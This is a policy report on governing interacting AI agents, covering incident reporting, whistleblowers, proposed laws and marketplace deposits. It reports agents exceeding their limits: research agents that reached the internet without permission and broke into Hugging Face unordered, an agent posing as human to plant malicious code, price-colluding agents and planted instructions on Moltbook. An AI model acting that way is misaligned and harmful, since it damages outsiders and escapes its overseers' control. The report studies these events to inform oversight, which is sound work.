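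A materially higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest part to prove. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company without orders is some evidence of it, but is far less serious than 50 deaths. The state's answer is defensible, although Snow gave that answer 16 days before the investigators published their evidence.

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models fits better, but only for the minority of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which probably exempts the unreleased research model. The exclusion would not cover Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU. The break-in also looks like the serious cybersecurity breach that the code of practice describes. OpenAI could argue that the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, and that code theft is not serious harm to property.

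The table assumes that OpenAI became aware of its role on 20 July and that its models exceeded the computing thresholds. The table's answers are inferences from the rules, except for the Californian officials' view.

| Rule | Did it apply in July? | Was the attack reportable? | Who would report to whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, it started on 2 August | No, the agents were not a high-risk system | Nobody | None |
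| EU duty for general-purpose models | Yes | Arguably, for the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI to the AI Office | 25 July under the code |
| SB 53 | Yes | Doubtful, and officials say no | OpenAI to the Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | No, it starts in January 2027 | Doubtful, as in California | OpenAI to New York State | 23 July, had it applied |

All these dates fall after 21 July, when OpenAI told the public, so even the strictest reading would not have led to an earlier warning. It might not have led to a fuller one either, because the existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI did contact law enforcement and other authorities.

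None of the rules would clearly have required a report on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board and a warning could still have prevented the attack. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a company that had not recognised the danger would have had nothing to put in the summary.

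### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even if nobody was harmed. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or reveal a security failure. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report in May, when its agents first reached the internet without permission.

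The drawback is that authorities would receive many more reports, many of them about nothing serious. If an authority received 2,000 a month and spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about seven full-time staff. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping urgent reports for the worst cases and collecting the rest periodically. A company in the middle of an emergency could send a short notice and explain later. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how to sort that information as one of the state's main choices.

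OpenAI, which opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Better wording may not be enough if companies don't comply. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

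### Confidential reports and whistleblowers

Companies will probably admit more if their reports stay private. SB 53 reports go to the state, not the public, and New York exempts its reports from public records law. But if OpenAI had reported its agents' message board in confidence, Hugging Face would have learned nothing from the report unless an official had warned it. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to be able to warn vulnerable companies, and would let developers anonymize or combine some reports. Anonymity makes interactions between agents harder to trace, though, because investigators need to know which companies' agents interacted.

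A whistleblower can report what an employer leaves out. SB 53 protects employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who came across the agents' messages while repairing the software store might not be protected. Wider protection would bring in more mistaken reports and put more company secrets at risk. It would help less when the agents belong to several companies, since an employee usually sees only one company's side.

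Fernández Ashman and colleagues therefore want channels for outsiders too. The student who flagged the malicious code in the British government's test, for example, thought a human had written it. A form for outsiders should accept reports from people who do not know whose agent was involved, or whether it was an agent at all. That makes false reports more likely, so officials should check reports before accusing a company.

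### Compulsory investigations

Outside investigators can answer questions that a company avoids in its own report. METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's invitation, on agreed terms that excluded how OpenAI had responded. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes the bill would have covered the July attack.

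The EU has gone further for some systems. The July amendment lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises, question its staff, order it to keep records and appoint outside experts. A company that refuses an inspection could pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. But these powers mainly cover large online platforms and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. They may not cover tests of unreleased models, because they exist to enforce the Act. An inspector could also examine one traffic developer closely without examining the other.

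Investigations on the scale of July's are too expensive for most incidents. Staff may also be more guarded in compulsory investigations than with invited researchers, because a wrong answer could lead to a fine. It would make sense to reserve such investigations for serious harm, or for cases where several companies' reports conflict.

### One database for many small reports

A shared database could connect reports that mean little separately. If both traffic developers and the ambulance service reported the same evening's delays, software could match the times and places. The OECD already runs a public incident monitor, but it builds its entries from news articles, so it can't include what companies tell regulators in private. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident they learn of. Those notifications could become the basis for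 a confidential European database.

Such a database would be hard to share across borders. The EU can exchange confidential information with other countries only under an agreement, and Arnold and Llerena point out that some American state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of AI. A leak could also reveal unfixed weaknesses to attackers.

Incident counts would also need care, because three reports of one traffic jam could look like three incidents, while 10,000 overcharged hotels might produce no reports. A shared reference number would help remove duplicates, but the two traffic systems never exchanged a message that could carry one. The ambulance service would probably have to make the first useful report, because only its crew knew where they had been stuck.

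## Do interacting agents need rules of their own?

Even if the ambulance crew's report reached the right official, that official might have no power over how two towns' traffic systems treat each other. People who want new law to fill such gaps argue roughly as follows:

1. Interaction between agents creates risks that no single firm can control.
2. The firms that run the agents do not bear the full cost of the harm.
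3. Existing law deals with one system at a time.
4. Interacting agents therefore need public rules of their own.

### Can one firm control the risk?

The July attack is a poor example of a risk that no single firm can control, because OpenAI ran all the agents and could have stopped them. Hugging Face, the victim, had no control over the agents, but that is true of victims in any attack.

Reid and colleagues describe a better example, in which many households let agents choose their supplier. Suppose 100,000 households use agents to choose among four electricity suppliers, each with 25,000 customers. One supplier cuts its price by £1 a month, and the other 75,000 agents switch to it overnight. It has bought electricity for only 25,000 homes, so it must buy electricity for the other 75,000 at short notice. This costs an extra £20 per home, or £1.5 million in total. When it raises its price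 to recover the loss, all 100,000 agents switch to the next-cheapest supplier, which also hasn't bought enough electricity for them.

No household could have prevented this by switching off its own agent. The cheap supplier could have accepted only 5,000 new customers a day, but that would help only until a supplier without such a limit cut its price. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would give suppliers time to respond. The operator of a shared marketplace could impose this delay, so a risk that no single participant can control can sometimes be controlled by someone other than the government.

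Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned Reid and colleagues' report, accepts that no single organisation can fully see, control or manage the risks of interacting agents.

### Do firms bear the cost?

Interacting agents sometimes need rules of their own. The bakery chain paid for forty tonnes of flour it could not store, so it has a strong reason to fix its ordering agent. Firms whose agents collude on prices have less reason to act, because they usually gain while their customers pay more.

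Customers may not even notice a loss, which makes them unlikely to punish the firm for it. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week-long market in which Anthropic had Claude agents trade goods for 69 of its employees. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. People with weaker agents got worse deals overall, but they rated the fairness of those deals almost exactly as everyone else did.

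This supports making firms pay for more of the harm their agents cause, but it doesn't show that agents need special rules. Changes to liability or competition law might be enough, at least where victims can find out what happened.

### Does existing law cover only one system at a time?

Laws and norms deal with individuals or organisations, and nobody is sure how to treat a swarm, according to the introduction to Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*, an interview with the philosopher Christian List. List helped develop the idea of "group agency", under which a company or a state is itself an agent with goals. The idea might fit the July group, which mostly worked towards one aim, but it would not fit the flour weekend, because the bakery's and miller's agents had no common goal.

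Some areas of law already deal with several actors at once. Stock-market circuit breakers pause a whole market, competition law can reach rivals that share pricing software, and courts have divided losses between several wrongdoers for a century. Laws written specifically for AI more often deal with one system at a time. The EU's reporting rules and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act both start from one company's system.

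Even if all three premises were true, a government would still need a rule that worked. It could, for example, require firms to test how their agents behave in groups, but Reid and colleagues find a wide gap between researchers' simplified simulations and real deployments. The number of possible situations grows very quickly with each extra agent, and the agents adapt to one another during the test. A compulsory test that missed the main dangers could make matters worse by certifying agents that were still dangerous.

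### What nobody can fix at each tier

Reid and colleagues' report makes no policy recommendations, but it identifies who could act on each risk. The table combines their analysis with some inference about the limits of each actor's power.

| Governance tier | Who can act | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation can limit, monitor and stop all its agents | A reliable test of the whole group, and keeping future models' reasoning readable |
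| Several under agreed rules | Each firm controls its own agents, and the platform can set delays, quotas and record-keeping rules | Surges that spread between platforms, and price rises that suit every participant |
| No common authority | Each firm can restrict its own agent and treat strangers as untrustworthy | Monitoring the whole population of agents, or isolating one that infects others |

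Even a company that owns all its agents depends on decisions by model developers. Its staff can read an agent's reasoning only because today's models reason in human language. Developers may accidentally make this reasoning harder to read when they train models to work more efficiently. A developer that gave up some performance to keep its models' reasoning readable would help everyone who supervises agents, but might lose customers to rivals that did not.

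In open environments, an incident can start far from the companies it affects. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for the agents reading it. An agent that obeys may pass the instructions to agents at companies that have never dealt with Moltbook. Each company sees one odd action on its own system, and nobody is responsible for combining the companies' reports.

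An agent can also move between tiers without its owner noticing. For example, a customer's agent might persuade a shop's agent to continue a negotiation outside the marketplace where they met. The marketplace's records, delays and dispute procedure would no longer cover the deal, but the shop might still be relying on them.

### Would contracts and ordinary caution be enough?

Many firms are already careful with AI agents, even without a special law. Reid and colleagues report that firms in sectors such as finance often confine customer-facing agents to narrow tasks and fixed procedures. Many other agents never get beyond experiments because a company's risk staff won't approve behaviour they can't predict.

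Firms can also fix many failures between themselves. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on computer servers, realises it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that has lasted days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Without a statute, the company could have made the agent check again before committing, and the marketplace could have allowed a cooling-off period.

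Technical limits can be stricter than legal ones. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that how programmers build software already addresses several worries about agents, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. An employee with the company chequebook can write any cheque and face the consequences later, whereas a software agent has to send a payment request to the bank's server, which can reject it.

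These arguments are persuasive for firms that have chosen to deal with each other, but weaker for outsiders, who signed no contract, and for consumers who run powerful agents at home with no risk department to stop them. A server also does little against price-fixing, since each price looks ordinary on its own.

### Should developers fix the models instead?

One improvement to a widely used model can change thousands of firms' agents at once, much faster than a legislature could. In Anthropic's experiments, newer models ended more of their conflicts by agreement and were better at spotting liars. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, see the Hugging Face attack as a sign of what today's models can't do. People can ask whether a plan still makes sense when they meet an obstacle, but Archer and Suhendra think a language model only extends the story it is already in.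 They doubt that more tools, or learning from outcomes, would be enough to change this.

Better models would help with any failure that starts in a single agent, but Baronchelli describes an experiment in which a group had a bias that its members lacked. Agents earned a reward whenever they chose the same name for something as a partner did. The groups settled on shared names. Sometimes they came to strongly prefer one name even though no agent showed that preference when tested alone, so a developer who examined the model by itself would not have found the bias.

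The instructions firms give their agents also matter, and the developer does not write most of them. Baronchelli cites work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, who found that language-model agents, like the simpler pricing programs, learned to charge more than the competitive price. Small, harmless-looking changes in the wording of the agents' instructions changed how far prices rose.

### Would rules written now be the wrong ones?

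Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and the potential for mischief grows with the number. The number of agents is a bad measure of danger, though a limit would be easy to understand. The flour weekend involved only two agents. Anthropic used 45 to do useful work finding security flaws. A company could also get around the limit by dividing 10,000 agents into more than a thousand groups of nine that all read the same files.

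Technical rules can be premature if they rely on unfinished standards. If a government had made April's draft internet standard for agent identity compulsory, firms would have had to comply with a security section that was still a placeholder.

Rules can also favour large companies. Suppose an inventory, constant monitoring and secure logs cost £50,000 a year, however many agents a firm has. A start-up with five agents would pay £10,000 per agent, and a bank with 10,000 agents would pay £5. In practice, costs would rise somewhat with the number of agents, but the bank would keep most of its advantage. Exempting small firms would solve this, but it would also leave out some of the least careful operators.

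Voluntary standards avoid some of these problems, because experts can revise them without a new law and small firms can adopt them gradually. But a firm that restrains its agents may lose business. Reid and colleagues warn that when several firms' agents draw on a shared resource, the agents that hold back quickly lose out to those that don't. A voluntary standard should therefore work better for logs, which help a firm investigate its own failures, than for fishing quotas.

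### The objection that it was only a test

The summer's best-known incidents happened during tests for which OpenAI and the British AI Security Institute had switched off some safeguards. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its safeguards make a large difference. Critics of new legislation can fairly argue that incidents in such tests do not justify Congress regulating a bakery's ordering agent.

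However, the tests involved real servers at Hugging Face and real programmers on GitHub, and neither the company nor the programmers had agreed to take part. Such tests will continue, so outsiders will remain at risk. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the July events to justify rules for every business with an agent, but it does not undermine the case for rules for the laboratories. Wider rules need other evidence, such as German petrol prices and the conflicts between agents that Anthropic saw in real use. That evidence is less dramatic, and as far as anyone knows, the petrol stations were not using language models.

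### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The main American bill on agents after the July attack is aimed at organisations that use them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House of Representatives on 9 September 2026. Congressman Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), and Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe its contents. NIST, the federal standards agency, would write standards and guidance on how an organisation can:

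- keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent on its systems;
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, planted instructions and behaviour outside their approved limits;
- keep tamper-proof logs of what agents do;
- allow, deny or withdraw an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time.

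NIST would have a year after the bill became law to produce the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors bidding for new work would have to follow them. Gottheimer's office calls this a requirement, while Axios writes only that the bill "would push for" it. Federal agencies would have to apply the same safeguards when they buy and use agents.

The bill is most useful against agents that nobody knew were there, such as one an employee switched on or one included in a supplier's software. Better monitoring might also have helped OpenAI in July, if somebody had acted on the alerts.

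But the duties apply inside each organisation's own systems. In the flour weekend, the bakery and the miller could both have had perfect agent inventories, verified identities and complete logs, and the flour would still have arrived. Either could have blocked the other's agent, but only after noticing a problem. Despite its name, the bill would do more to make firms' own agents visible than to govern how those agents interact.

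The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks, the domain-name seller GoDaddy, and Infoblox, which sells software for managing the internet's address system. Infoblox praises the bill for promoting ways to find agents by building on that system. This would be good for Infoblox's business, though an open system would also be better for small firms than one vendor's private registry.

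Axios reported in September that other AI bills had made little progress in Congress. The Stop Rogue AI Act does not appear to have advanced since then, and like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January. Even if Congress passed it this month, NIST's standards might not appear until the end of 2027.

A bill from Senator Mark Warner comes closer to regulating the interaction itself. According to a draft summary from his office (2026), large online platforms would have to give agents secure access, and each agent would have to make clear to a website that it had valid authority. Users could change agents freely, which would help smaller suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents. A slow or cautious registry could keep new suppliers out, so regulators would be able to approve services quickly, according to the summary.

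### Changing the world that agents share

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) compares agents to a hundred fishing boats that get a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a catch. The captains who turned back earn nothing, so fewer of them may do so next time. Bariach and Law conclude that training well-behaved agents is essential but not enough, because some agents will always have worse values or none. They call for investing as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

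Unlike a captain who remembers an empty hold, a deployed model usually does not learn from a single failure. The pressure is more likely to come through owners, who switch to a rival's pushier agent when they see it get better results. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies a similar pressure in a simplified model economy. It examines which built-in principles would keep a population of agents well-behaved while individual agents drift, including whether agents that enforce norms on others can help, as people who punish cheats do in human societies.

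Reid and colleagues point to older research on shared resources, which found that communities can avoid ruining a fishery or pasture if they monitor its use, enforce quotas and increase penalties for repeated offences. A platform might similarly slow down agents that make too many requests, suspend those that persist, and keep a record of past conduct that other agents can check. The record would help only if a suspended agent could not return under a new name.

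In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that people should make such choices before a market among agents forms on its own. They classify agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how easily their effects spill into the human economy. They think the world is heading for an agent economy that nobody designed and whose effects spill over easily. Their suggestions include auctions to share resources fairly.

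*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes seven principles for organising agents, but warns that an arrangement can make a group more capable without directing it towards anything desirable. The July agents, for example, developed rules about ownership, holds and vetoes by themselves, and then used them during an attack on another company.

Somebody also has to run the institutions. Bariach and Law draw on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose answer to disorder was a single sovereign. Baronchelli thinks it is more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide powers among several institutions, as markets do. A stock exchange can pause trading in seconds, a regulator can spend months investigating, and a court can order compensation. No institution yet has the job of pausing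 agents on the open internet that quickly.

### Rules across borders

Australia and Singapore offer official advice on agents. The Australian report states that it does not commit the government to any course of action. Singapore's guidance on registries of trusted agents is also only advice. The companies that most need such advice may not follow it.

International rules can work when countries want them to. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. Agreement on AI looks harder. In early September, American officials urged other members of the G20 group of large economies to take a hands-off approach.

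Aircraft also have to land at an airport, where officials can inspect them. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* predicts that a group of agents could run on several companies' models and dozens of cloud services, which would make it extremely difficult to dismantle. A regulator would then need help from many companies, probably in several countries, and the group might keep running if even one of them refused or responded slowly.

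In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), the law professor Eric Alston proposes that an agent should have to deposit money with a marketplace before it can trade there. An agent that broke a defined rule would automatically lose its deposit and could also lose its access, so nobody would have to identify its owner or win a case abroad to penalise it.

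Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent's anonymous owner £300. If a court has a 2% chance of finding the owner and imposing a £5,000 fine, the expected penalty is £100, so the owner still profits from cheating. If the marketplace detects 90% of violations and keeps a £500 deposit each time, the expected penalty is £450, which exceeds the £300 gain.

Alston says deposits already work in some blockchain networks and busy commercial marketplaces. But agents will adapt to whatever triggers the penalty, so Alston does not recommend one ideal design. A rival might also try to provoke an honest agent into breaking a rule. And for a harm such as two mills quietly keeping towels at £6, it is not obvious when a deposit should be lost.

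The larger limitation is that deposits suit places where agents trade. The agent in the British test was pretending to be human, so a deposit could have stopped it only if GitHub had demanded one from every volunteer who offered to correct a program.
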